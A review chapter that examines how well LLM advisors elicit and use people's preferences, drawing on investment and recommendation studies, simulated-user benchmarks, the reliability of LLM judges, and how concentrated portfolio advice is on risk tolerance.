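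A questionnaire also misses whatever it doesn't ask about. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,396 people who rated how important seven qualities of chatbot answers were to them, such as factuality and creativity, and then scored 29,347 answers from 21 LLMs. The feature most strongly associated with their scores was length, which the questionnaire hadn't mentioned. Answers one standard deviation longer received about 5.6 more points on a 100-point scale, after allowing for the prompt, the model and other features. What people wrote in their own words revealed more about this preference than the questionnaire did, as those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones.

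For the qualities that the questionnaire did cover, whether people's stated preferences looked informative depended on how the researchers measured each quality. People who cared more about a quality did not reliably give higher scores to answers that had more of it according to a text measure, such as the density of numbers and names for factuality. They did favour models that other participants perceived as strong on that quality. Even so, stated preferences were little help in predicting individual choices. The best use of personal information of any kind improved predictions by 0.13 percentage points, although most people had supplied only about six conversations to learn from.

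A simulated user's hidden weights are exact, so the error comes from how the simulator differs from a person. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured this difference on 165 customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. They had 451 people play the customer, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulated users, with the same LLM agent serving them all. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and up to 77.8% of those with simulators. Most general-purpose simulators made the task easier than people did, partly because they gave more details up front and kept cooperating when the agent made mistakes. Only 1% of GPT-4o's turns were short when playing the customer, compared with 29% of people's turns.

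*Lost in Simulation* (2026) used the same kind of shop tasks and found that the agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated success rates were too low on hard tasks and too high on moderately difficult ones, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct them.

These studies concern customers with a specific task. Simulating users with hidden preferences adds the problem of when they should reveal them. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark for shopping and travel, sets explicit rules for this: its simulated users state some preferences only in reply to a direct question, mention others only if the agent raises the specific attribute, and deflect general questions. An advisor that asks "Is there anything else I should know?" learns nothing, though a real traveller might well mention a bad knee. When Tsaknakis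 and colleagues let simulated users comment on drafts of a text summary instead of only answering questions, GPT-4o-mini's success rate on patent documents rose from 64% to 100%. The rate rose because the users were more forthcoming, not because the hidden preferences were easier.

A simulated user may not follow the hidden preferences that researchers give it. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, examined simulators that receive one set of traits for what a user likes and another for how long the user browses. The browsing trait interfered with the preferences. When this happens, the written preferences used as the reference for scoring no longer match how the simulated user acts.

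The remaining option is to infer preferences from what people choose. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) did this with people's priorities in heart transplantation. After a system had learned each person's preferences, the researchers gave that person ten more choices and checked whether the system predicted them. Among people who had also explained their reasoning in words, a simple weighted sum predicted 82.3% of choices, and the best method involving an LLM predicted 79.2%. This kind of test counts even hasty or mistaken choices as preferences.

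### When choices and inferred preferences disagree

Investors often choose hastily, so an advisor that predicts their choices perfectly may just be repeating their mistakes. *Conv-FinRe* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around this problem. Ten participants completed a questionnaire about their finances and attitude to risk, then used an investment simulation with real share prices of ten large American companies from August and September 2025. At each of 23 steps, they decided what to buy and saw how their portfolio had done, which gave the benchmark 230 test cases.

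Wang and colleagues assumed that a participant values a stock as follows:

U = return − λ × variance − γ × drawdown

All three quantities describe the previous seven days. Variance measures how much the returns fluctuated, and drawdown is the largest fall from a peak. Each is standardised, so it shows how far the stock is from the average of the ten. The weights λ and γ express how much the participant dislikes fluctuations and losses, and they stay the same throughout.

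Suppose stock A is one standard deviation above average on return and both kinds of risk, while stock B has an average return and is half a standard deviation below average on both kinds of risk. For a bold investor with λ = 0.2 and γ = 0.3, A is worth 1 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5 and B is worth 0 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25. For a cautious investor with λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.6, A is worth −0.4 and B is worth 0.7.

The researchers estimated the weights from each participant's choices. They assumed that the probability of choosing a stock is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If only A and B were available, the bold investor would pick A 56% of the time and the cautious one would pick B 75% of the time. The researchers then looked for the λ and γ that made a participant's actual choices most probable, with a penalty for extreme values of either.

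Financial experts then turned each pair of weights into a short description of the participant's attitude to risk. Participants gave their descriptions an average of 7.8 on a 0-to-9 scale for how well they matched their own thinking. That is encouraging, but people tend to accept vague descriptions of themselves, so a fairer test would have mixed in descriptions written for other participants.

Wang and colleagues turned the participants' questionnaires and recorded choices into simulated conversations, so the participants never talked to the LLMs. At each step, an LLM read the conversation so far, the market data, and recommendations from three simulated advisors. One advisor followed the participant's estimated values, one followed recent gains, and one considered only the risk penalties. The LLM then ranked the ten stocks.

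The table shows how the rankings compared with the estimated values and with the actual choices. In the first column, 1 means the ranking exactly followed the order of the estimated values. The last two columns use Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from −1 to 1.

| Model | Score against estimated values | Actual choice ranked first | Agreement with estimated values | Agreement with recent gains |
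|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.73 | 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.97 | 36% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 42% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.94 | 29% | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.94 | 30% | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.92 | 37% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.92 | 50% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| XuanYuan3-70B | 0.92 | 54% | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Llama-3.3 agreed most with the estimated values but ranked the participant's actual choice first in only 36% of cases. XuanYuan3, a model tuned for finance, did so in 54% of cases but agreed least with the estimated values. Wang and colleagues see a tension between giving rational advice and imitating noisy behaviour. Access to the conversation history lowered XuanYuan3's and Qwen2.5's agreement with the estimated values, which suggests that they copied earlier choices instead of learning from them.

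The tension is real, but the table supports it less strongly than it appears to. The scores against estimated values are all between 0.92 and 0.97, while a random order scores 0.73. GPT-5.2 matched the fewest choices but did not score highest against the estimated values. The LLMs could also see the recommendation based on those values, so a high score may only mean that they followed it.

A bigger problem with treating the estimated values as the rational standard is that Wang and colleagues fitted the formula to the same choices it is then supposed to correct. Anything that λ and γ can't explain counts as noise, but when a choice doesn't match the formula, the formula may be wrong. Someone who already owns plenty of Amazon might sensibly buy Procter & Gamble to spread their risk, but the formula values every stock in isolation. The only benefit it includes is the past week's return, which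 someone saving for twenty years has little reason to care about. This is also why agreement with estimated values and agreement with recent gains are nearly identical in every row.

### Who does the scoring

Scorers must decide whether a description such as "likes steady payers" counts as a preference for dividends. Takayanagi and colleagues did this by hand, which is feasible for 120 sessions. Larger studies usually use an LLM judge and check a sample of its decisions against human ones.

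LLM judges agree well with human raters when the question is narrow. In *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (2025), four researchers decided whether each of 200 responses followed a stated preference. The judge's agreement with their majority vote had a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In *BenchPreS* (2026), the judge agreed with human annotators on 88.67% of 300 outputs. This percentage is harder to interpret because it includes chance agreement, which is common when both raters say yes most of the time.

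Grading how much of a profile an interview has covered is harder, even for people. In *SparkMe* (2026), three annotators rated how fully 100 sets of interview notes covered the facts in a worker's profile, on a scale from 1 to 5. All three gave the same rating in only 39% of cases. When people's ratings differ by a point, they can't be used to show that an LLM judge is accurate to within a point.

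The choice of judge can also determine the result. Tsaknakis and colleagues checked how often candidate judges followed their instructions. GPT-4o, the judge they used, did so in 74% of conversations, GPT-4o-mini in 41% and Mistral-7B in 11%. Three Claude models made these assessments by majority vote, and no human confirmed them. Errors matter especially in this benchmark because a single pass ends the conversation in success. If a judge wrongly passed 5% of unsatisfactory answers, and its errors were independent, an advisor that learned nothing about the user would have a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten turns.

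LLM judges seem less suitable for rating how a conversation felt to the user. In the customer-service study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than its users did, and overestimated how willing they would be to use it again. It was slightly too strict about whether the task had been completed. The benchmark's automatic check also did poorly, as people rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations it had marked as failures.

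### Whether an LLM's judgments fit any one set of preferences

Some systems use an LLM to express a user's preferences as numbers. PEBOL, for instance, uses an LLM's estimates of how well each item fits the user's answers. Treating these numbers as measurements of the user's preferences assumes the numbers are consistent with each other.

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this assumption with prices. They gave an LLM a description of someone's preferences, then asked it for the most that person would pay for an item and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another offer.

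An LLM's estimates of a user's preferences should agree whether it values each option separately or compares the options directly. Suppose it estimates that a traveller would pay up to $300 for a flight that costs $220, and up to $450 for one that costs $360. The first flight is worth $80 more to the traveller than it costs and the second $90 more, so the second flight's price could rise by $10 before the traveller stopped preferring it. If the LLM is then asked to compare the flights directly and answers that the second would have to be $30 cheaper for the traveller to prefer it, the two methods lead to different recommendations.

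The researchers asked each of six models 300 such questions about flights, apartments and hotels, 15 times each. They then looked for the dollar values that best fitted each model's average answers. They let each item have any value, so a wrong assumption about which features matter could not explain a poor fit. They ran this test separately for nine descriptions of a person's preferences, three for each type of purchase.

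Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B failed the test for all nine descriptions, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed for four. Qwen had the largest remaining error on hotels, so it was not more consistent in practice. It may have failed less often because its answers varied too much for the test to detect a stable contradiction. Typical errors were 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. The hotel questions had a different structure, with only three rooms at three prices each, so the gap may be due to that structure rather than to hotels themselves.

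Most of the inconsistency was between the two kinds of question. Depending on the model, the direct comparison differed reliably from the comparison calculated from separate prices in 42% to 88% of 48 cases. The two methods clearly favoured opposite offers in 2% to 12.5% of cases. So rewording a question usually changes the estimated size of a preference, and occasionally changes which option is preferred. If a researcher uses an LLM's numbers as reference preferences, an advisor's score could therefore depend on how the researcher phrased the request.

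Ford and colleagues tested consistency, not accuracy, and had no human answers for comparison. People also contradict themselves when they state what they would pay, but whether they do so more or less than these models is unknown. The researchers propose asking the same questions of the people whose preferences the descriptions express, which would also show whether either kind of question recovers what those people want.

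## How often elicitation succeeds and why it fails

The best evidence on how well an LLM elicits investment preferences from real people is still the first stage of an experiment Takayanagi and colleagues published in April 2025. They recruited 64 adults at their university who were interested in investing, and got usable data from 60. Each participant played one of the three assigned investors in conversation with the LLM advisor, then repeated the exercise with a different version of the advisor, for a total of 120 sessions. Some versions had instructions to sound extroverted or conscientious. For comparison, a human financial expert interviewed three participants per role, using the same instructions as the LLM.

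The table shows elicitation accuracy, on which random answers would score 0.50.

| Assigned investor | Human expert | Plain LLM | Extroverted LLM | Conscientious LLM | LLM average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth-oriented healthcare enthusiast | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Conservative income seeker | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Risk-taking value investor | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
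| Average | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

The LLM did as well as the expert with the growth investor, nearly as well with the income seeker, and barely better than guessing with the risk-taking investor, so its overall average of 0.70 poorly predicts how it would do with any particular client.

The expert's scores rest on very few conversations. Each role had three participants with three preferences each, so a score of 0.78 means seven of nine preferences were captured, and 0.89 means eight. If errors are independent, an interviewer who captures 82% of preferences in the long run would get at least eight of nine about half the time, so the gap for the income seeker could easily be chance. An interviewer who captures 53% would do so only about 3% of the time, so the gap for the risk-taking investor is probably real. The study had only one expert, so it is unclear how typical 0.85 is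 of the profession.

The advisor ran on Llama-3.1 8B, which was small even when the sessions took place in late 2024. A current model would probably follow the conversation better. But some errors began with the participants, and a better model would help with those only if it detected them.

### Where the conversations went wrong

Takayanagi and colleagues analysed the failures and found that some participants had given the advisor wrong information. Some confused growth stocks, which investors buy because they expect the company to expand quickly, with value stocks, which look cheap relative to the company's earnings or assets. Others mixed up cyclical companies, whose profits rise and fall with the economy, and non-cyclical ones. Carmakers are cyclical, but electricity companies are not, because people buy about as much electricity in a recession as in a boom.

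The risk-taking value investor wants undervalued companies in cyclical sectors, so this role depends on both distinctions. A participant who infers from the narrative that the investor cares about long-term potential might well answer "growth" when the advisor asks them to choose between value and growth.

Other errors came from the model, which sometimes added preferences to the profile that the participant didn't have. Takayanagi and colleagues call this preference hallucination. An LLM generates each word from everything in its context, so its instructions or other parts of the conversation can override what the user said. The researchers think preference hallucination is more likely when users are unsure or contradict themselves, presumably because their answers then contain less clear information about what they want.

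In one example, an investor gives conflicting preferences, expressing an interest in the consumer discretionary sector but also opting for non-cyclical stocks. Consumer discretionary companies sell things that people can put off buying, such as cars, holidays and new clothes. Households cut this spending first when money is short, which makes the sector cyclical.

The investor may like these companies and not realise that "non-cyclical" rules them out. In that case the advisor should keep the sector and drop "non-cyclical". Or the investor may understand "non-cyclical" and want something that holds up in a recession, but not know which sectors do. Then the advisor should keep "non-cyclical" and suggest food or household goods instead. Or the investor may understand both terms, like the companies and dislike the swings, but not yet have decided how much volatility to accept in order to own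 them.

The advisor can't tell which of these is true from what the investor has said so far, so it has to ask. It could say that carmakers and hotel chains often lose a lot of their value in a recession, and ask whether the investor would still want to own them. An advisor that writes the profile without asking must discard one of the two statements or make up something that reconciles them.

Takayanagi and colleagues don't report how many errors came from participants and how many from the model, so it is hard to say how much a better model would raise the 0.53. The expert scored eight out of nine, which suggests that a skilled interviewer can get past the confusion, though this result comes from only three conversations.

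### Questions that narrow too early

Tsaknakis and colleagues (October 2025) used simulated users, which allowed them to vary the topic and the number of hidden preferences. GPT-4o played the users. The four advisors were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, all of them small models and all now well out of date. Averaged over the four models, the share of conversations that produced an answer satisfying every hidden preference ranged from 32% to 98%:

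| Topic | One hidden preference | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 98% | 97% | 91% |
| Personal finance | 83% | 76% | 81% |
| Pet ownership | 86% | 76% | 69% |
| Restaurants for travellers | 83% | 44% | 39% |
| Shopping | 62% | 42% | 32% |

These rates overstate how well the advisors would serve real clients, because only one of up to ten answers had to satisfy the judge, whereas a real client may act on the first recommendation. Each topic also had only ten users, run three times, so small differences, such as the rise from 76% to 81% in personal finance, are weak evidence of a real change.

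Success generally falls as the number of preferences rises, partly because the advisor has to satisfy all of them at once. An advisor that satisfies a single preference 86% of the time would satisfy three independent ones only 64% of the time (0.86³), even if each were just as easy to discover. The actual figure for pet ownership is 69%. Restaurants are the only topic where success drops much faster than this calculation predicts.

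The topic matters at least as much. Three hidden preferences about medical care were easier to elicit than one about shopping, possibly because the relevant questions for a patient are fairly standard, while a shopper's wishes can concern almost anything.

The restaurant conversations show one way questioning goes wrong. With the visitor to Mumbai who avoids spicy food, GPT-4o-mini asks about cuisine, then fine or casual dining, then dietary restrictions, and the user mentions the spice in reply to this third question. Qwen also begins with cuisine, and the user mentions authentic Indian dishes. Qwen then asks which regions interest them, which dishes from Maharashtra they would like to try, and whether they are coming for a festival. It asks about dietary restrictions only in its fifth question. Each question follows naturally from the conversation, but three in a row concern details of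 a cuisine the user may be unable to eat.

The user's answers encouraged this. The researchers had given the simulated user only a preference about spice, so GPT-4o, which played the user, made up the interest in Maharashtra when Qwen asked about regions, and Qwen pursued it. People may similarly make up preferences when asked about something they have never considered.

Qwen took two extra turns in this conversation because it narrowed too early. An advisor that stopped after three or four questions would have missed the spice preference. Likewise, an investment advisor that hears "technology" might ask about chips or software, then about American or Asian chipmakers, and never learn that the client needs the money next year. Across all the restaurant conversations with one hidden preference, GPT-4o-mini needed 2.8 turns on average and Qwen 4.2, counting each failure as ten turns. But broad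 questions don't guarantee success. With a second hidden preference, GPT-4o-mini's success rate on restaurants fell from 90% to 40%.

Tsaknakis and colleagues also had the models play Twenty Questions. GPT-4o-mini identified landmarks in 93% of games when it was told the object was a landmark, and in 13% when it wasn't. It identified animals equally well either way, apparently because most models start by asking whether the object is a living thing. The advisor in the investment experiment had a list of topics to cover, so its task was the easier version of this problem, but it still averaged only 0.70.

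The most frequent mistakes were neglecting or contradicting a preference the user had already revealed, and applying a known preference only partially. The success rates therefore reflect both how well the advisor elicits preferences and how well it uses them.

### Tests on models from 2026

Newer models often fail simply because they don't ask about the user's preferences. *τ-Rec-Books* (Narasimhan and Narasimhan, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol and three models with publicly downloadable weights (Qwen 3.8 27B, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash) on finding a suitable book in a catalogue of 20,000. A simulated user might want science fiction for young adults, published no later than 2001. The simulated user's answers come from fixed rules rather than a language model.

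When the user stated every requirement at the start, the models succeeded 97.5% of the time on average. When the user stated one requirement and revealed the others only if asked, success fell to 75.6%, although a single question about genre, language, country and date would have brought out every requirement about the book itself. The researchers then told the models that the user might have unstated requirements and that they should ask about them before recommending a book. With this instruction, every model succeeded at least 93.1% of the time. The models could elicit the requirements, but without the instruction they often went straight to a recommendation.

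This habit is a problem if real users behave similarly. Narasimhan and Narasimhan also examined 11,348 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Users stated 36% of their first requirements about genre, era or origin unprompted, 52% in answer to a question, and 12% only after a suggestion. An advisor that never asked would have had to guess roughly half of these requirements or wait for the user to object.

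Telling a model to ask questions doesn't always help this much. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao et al., 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 web browser tasks, such as booking a stay or sending an email. GPT-5.6 played 44 people who put the tasks in their own words and sometimes left out a requirement. Average task completion fell from 69% with the original instructions to 44% with these requests. Completion of these requests ranged from 40% for simulated older adults to 50% for simulated experts in the field. The models asked 609 questions, fewer than one for every four conversations, and only 24% of them were about a requirement the user had left out. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question wasn't enough to recover the loss.

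Missing information explains only part of that loss. In about 60% of the cases where a request lost points, the model addressed what the user had asked for but got something wrong. Requiring a model to ask a question also doesn't help unless the question is about the right thing. In the book test, the catalogue showed which few fields mattered, but a task on the open web has no such list.

Both tests used simulated users, but recent models have interviewed real people too, though for a different purpose. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had two DeepSeek models interview 46 adults for about an hour each. The interviews covered ten areas of psychology and included three to five follow-up questions based on the person's answers. Participants then said what they would do in 25 everyday dilemmas, and GPT-5 tried to predict their answers from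 the interviews.

When predicting people's choices in dilemmas, GPT-5 scored 40.0% with the full interview and 39.2% with no information about the person. Predicting the most common answer among the other participants scored 40.7%. Follow-up questions tailored to the person were no more useful than four fixed ones. Claude Opus 5.5 examined 453 wrong predictions, and in 85% of them it found nothing in the transcript that favored the person's choice over the alternatives. A model from another company matched 91% of its classifications, but no human checked them. People had described their values and fears in general terms, which seldom indicated what they would choose in a particular dilemma.

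Interviews may work better when the questions are closer to the decision. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026), an LLM interviewed people about what they like in images and how images affect them, and the resulting system outperformed humans at assessing images for an individual's taste. The system also extracted features from the images, so the interviews may not fully explain the result. Still, the contrast suggests that an investment advisor would learn more by asking what a client would do if a particular fund fell by a fifth than by asking whether they are cautious.

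As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated Takayanagi and colleagues' experiment with human users and a current model, so it is unknown whether a current model would still do little better than guessing with the risk-taking investor.

### What makes preferences harder to elicit

Unlike the participants who confused growth with value stocks, users often have no answer to give until someone helps them form one. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI's help. For each of ten features, such as price, neckline and material, participants could state a preference or ask for examples or an explanation. Every participant needed help with at least one feature. Participants went on to state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after reading an explanation. Most people have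 bought a sweater before, so they would probably need more help with a less familiar purchase such as bonds.

The researchers then built simulated shoppers who can't answer some questions until the advisor has shown them an example or explained a technical feature. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had up to five turns to learn what such a shopper wanted from a catalogue of clothes, films or books. No model uncovered more than 54% of the shopper's preferences on average in any catalogue. The models asked questions and showed examples, but didn't volunteer explanations of technical features. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm things the shopper had already said clearly, and it stopped after two turns in 37% of conversations. It led the shopper to the right item 57.0% of the time when the shopper could answer any question, but 27.7% when some preferences required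 examples or explanations.

The size of that drop depends on how Saracay and colleagues decided which features a shopper needs explained. They inferred this from each user's past purchases or ratings. For books, this method classified the author's name as something every user needed explained, although real readers can usually name an author they like. The human study is better evidence that people need help, and the simulation mainly shows that models rarely offer help beyond a question or an example.

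Wishes that can't be met are difficult to handle even when the user can state them clearly. *AcCoRD* (August 2026) tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5.1 and three other models with simulated shoppers and travellers. Satisfaction scores were about 0.7 to 0.95 for preferences that users had only left unstated. They were lower for wishes that were impossible to fulfil, because the model had to notice the problem and agree on a fallback with the user. An advisor faces the same problem with the investor who wants non-cyclical consumer discretionary stocks, and has to explain that few such stocks exist, then find out which half of the wish matters more. Preferences that came up only during the conversation were the hardest. Encouraging models to reason about their own uncertainty didn't solve this, and the weaker models asked so many questions that they ran out of turns before finishing the task.

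*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models from mid-2025 and earlier on planning trips for simulated travellers. With the total number of preferences held constant, the models chose better when the preferences were spread over more items, such as a flight, a hotel and a rental car, than when they were concentrated on fewer. Longer conversations didn't reliably help, because many became repetitive or drifted off the subject.

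The travellers in this test also never state a preference outright. One who wants a direct flight might say that their schedule is tight and that they like to spend as little time in transit as possible. Even a model that asks about the right thing has to work out what the answer implies. The table shows how many preferences the travellers revealed in up to 20 turns. The last column counts hints that the traveller volunteered because the conversation had stalled for a while.

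| Model | Preferences revealed | In reply to the model | Volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 34% | 26% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32% | 19% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 24% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 24% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14% | 11% | 3% |

These percentages are far below the 70% that Llama-3.1 8B achieved with human participants, but the two tests are hardly comparable. The investment advisor had a short list of topics, and participants could answer it directly. The travel figures can also overstate what the model learned, because a preference counts as revealed once the traveller has hinted at it, whether or not the model understood the hint. A good recommendation doesn't prove that the model understood the traveller either. When Qian and colleagues allowed several suggestions per item and counted the best one, GPT-4o's score more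 than doubled, from 0.33 to 0.71, while the share of preferences revealed to it fell from 27% to 15%.

In a third condition of the book test, the user refused to state at least one requirement and only accepted or rejected the books that the model proposed. Average success fell to 28.3%. In one conversation, the user wanted science fiction for young adults but wouldn't say more about the genre. DeepSeek searched the catalogue 93 times and proposed *I, Robot*, which the user rejected. It then recommended *Fahrenheit 451* without first checking whether the user would accept it. The recommendation failed because the catalogue doesn't list that book as young adult fiction.

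Real users are rarely this stubborn, and many who turn down a suggestion will say why. But a client who rejects three technology funds in a row has revealed something even without giving a reason. Narasimhan and Narasimhan wrote a simple program that uses each rejection to rule out possible requirements, and it solved 129 of the 135 tasks of this kind for which a suitable book existed. A second program, which ignored what the rejections implied and proposed popular books until the user accepted one, solved 84. The LLMs did only about as well as this second program when they were told to propose a book before recommending it.

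## Whether the advice uses everything the user said

An advisor can record everything relevant about a client and still base its advice on one answer. If it correctly records the 61-year-old trader's finances but still recommends 90% in stocks, better questions would not help.

Ross and Lo tested for this problem in April 2026. Their models worked from written profiles, so poor questioning could not be to blame.

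### Predicting the advice from the client's traits

The 1,000 synthetic clients differed in age, income, savings, debt, number of dependants, risk tolerance, investment experience, timeline, education and marital status. Ross and Lo generated them by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads each trait evenly over its range and keeps the traits nearly unrelated. No two of the five numerical traits had a correlation above 0.07. If the older clients had also been the cautious ones, it would have been hard to tell whether age or caution had lowered their stock share. But the sample contains some odd people, such as low earners with millions in savings, so the results might differ for a realistic mix of clients.

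Four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and its smaller versions Mini and Nano) divided each client's money among 20 products, from a savings account to cryptocurrency. Ross and Lo grouped the products into seven asset classes and, for each class, fitted a simple statistical model to predict the LLM's allocation from the client's traits. They tried a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and a ridge regression, which adds up weighted traits, and kept the one that predicted better for clients not used in the fitting.

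The fitted model shows how much each trait contributes to the predictions. Ross and Lo rescaled these contributions into shares that add up to 1, then calculated the concentration:

Concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

Here s₁ is the first trait's share, and k is the number of traits. If risk tolerance has a share of 0.7, age 0.2 and timeline 0.1, the concentration is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. Three equal shares would give 0.33, and a single trait that determined everything would give 1.

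GPT-4o's stock allocations had a concentration of 0.78. Almost all of this came from risk tolerance, whose share of 0.882 contributes 0.778 when squared. The shares mean little if the fitted model can't reproduce the LLM's choices, but here it explained 88% of the variation in the allocations (an R-squared of 0.88).

The table gives the share of the most important trait, first without web search and then with it. For stocks and bonds, that trait was risk tolerance, and for tax-advantaged accounts, it was whether the client had an education goal.

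| Asset class | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 Nano | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 88.2% → 80.8% | 68.9% → 61.8% | 53.5% → 62.5% | 55.3% → 51.1% |
| Bonds | 74.4% → 75.0% | 57.6% → 54.4% | 38.9% → 45.5% | 51.9% → 43.1% |
| Tax-advantaged accounts | 83.8% → 60.7% | 44.7% → 20.3% | 70.2% → 51.3% | 72.5% → 61.4% |

Ross and Lo write that risk tolerance accounts for 57–88% of predictive weight across most models, while income hardly matters. That range fits the stock and bond figures for GPT-4o and Nano, but the figures without search for Mini and the full GPT-5.4 run from 39% to 55%. The predictive weight was therefore more evenly spread for the full GPT-5.4. Risk tolerance had a 55.3% share of the weight for its stock allocations, which implies a concentration between 0.31 and 0.51. Risk tolerance was still the most important trait for stocks and bonds in every model.

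### What the measure can show without a correct answer

Calculating concentration doesn't require knowing the correct portfolio for any client, because it only describes how the advice varies between clients. Ross and Lo argue that, whatever the right rule is, one trait shouldn't be enough to predict its recommendations well.

A high concentration isn't always a fault, though. GPT-4o's allocations to tax-advantaged accounts had a concentration of 0.70, almost as high as for stocks. But the two accounts available were a college savings plan and a health savings account, and a client who isn't saving for anyone's education has little use for the first, so one trait should dominate these allocations.

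Concentration can also be high when an advisor handles the dangerous cases well. An advisor might recommend 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% in stocks for the four levels of risk tolerance, but only 10% for anyone who needs the money soon. If one client in twenty needs it soon, risk tolerance accounts for 82% to 86% of the variation in the advice, depending on how one divides the joint effect of the two traits. That is close to GPT-4o's figure, yet this advisor would protect the 61-year-old man.

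This probably doesn't justify GPT-4o's result, because about a quarter of Ross and Lo's clients had a timeline of one to five years. If a quarter of clients in the example need their money soon, risk tolerance's share falls to between 42% and 56%. GPT-5.4's 55% is consistent with such a rule, but that doesn't show that the model followed one. The shares also don't indicate whether a factor raised or lowered the recommended amount of stocks, so a model that recommended more stocks to people with more debt could get the same score as one that recommended fewer.

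The measure is therefore best at detecting which traits the advice neglects. If income has a share near zero across a thousand varied clients, and the fitted model predicts the advice well, income had little influence on that advice, however often the LLM mentioned it. The measure does not assess whether the traits that did count led to a suitable portfolio.

### Web search and explanations

Web search had mixed effects, and the models almost never searched unless Ross and Lo required it. With search, GPT-4o's cash allocations depended much less on risk tolerance, whose share fell from 82% to 42%. Its bond allocations barely changed, and Mini relied on risk tolerance more than before for both stocks and bonds. Ross and Lo also report that the concentration of GPT-4o's stock allocations rose by 16%, but this conflicts with their appendix, which gives the largest share as 80.8%. If that share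 is right, the concentration can't exceed 0.69, which is lower than the 0.78 without search.

With search, the models spread each client's money over more asset classes but also gave different clients more similar portfolios. To measure similarity, Ross and Lo compared the weight of each product in two portfolios, then divided the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones. Two portfolios with half their money in the same products score 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. For GPT-5.4, the average score rose from 0.36 to 0.43, roughly equivalent to going from 53% to 60% of the money in common. Ross and Lo suggest that searching leads the models to the same current products.

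GPT-4o had the lowest similarity between clients' portfolios, 0.26, with or without search. But it also depended most on risk tolerance, so portfolios can differ a lot between clients without reflecting much about them.

The explanations are also not a reliable guide to whether the advice used what the client said. Ross and Lo had two LLM judges compare the explanations written with and without search for 100 clients. For GPT-5.4, the judges found the explanation with search more relevant to the client in 37% of comparisons, less relevant in 3%, and tied in the rest. With search, its explanations became somewhat more personal even though its portfolios became more alike. *One Advisor for the Whole World?*, which posed the same portfolio problem to leading models in 21 countries, found that the explanations referred to local conditions but the advice was nearly the same everywhere. The models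 also failed to take the household's balance sheet into account when the prompt stated it. A client who reads that the advisor "considered your debt" would have to ask again with a different amount of debt to find out whether it affected the advice.

### Compared with human advisors

In *Using large language models for financial advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025) tested 32 LLMs on 64 investor profiles. Ross and Lo report that Fieberg and colleagues found the same dependence on risk tolerance but considered it broadly appropriate in light of modern portfolio theory. In the simplest version of that theory, the investor's attitude to risk determines how to divide money between risky and safe assets, so the advice should depend strongly on it.

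The disagreement is partly about what the risk answer represents. The theory assumes that the advisor knows the investor's true attitude to risk, whereas a model has only a noisy statement of it. The simplest version of the theory also leaves out practical limits that suitability rules cover, such as needing the money next year. *Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice*, an earlier study by Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich (2023), concluded that GPT-4 could give suitable advice that reflected both risk tolerance and risk capacity, but found that its portfolios responded little to the investment horizon, an important part of risk capacity.

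Human advisors seem to use more of the profile. *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?* (Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues, 2024) analysed a 2015 experiment with 424 independent professional advisors in Germany and 450 lay people who had passed a short test of financial knowledge. Each participant read descriptions of five fictional investors, covering 14 characteristics, and decided how much of each investor's retirement savings to put in risky assets. When asked which characteristics they considered applicable, 75% of the professionals ticked age, 71% income and 69% risk tolerance.

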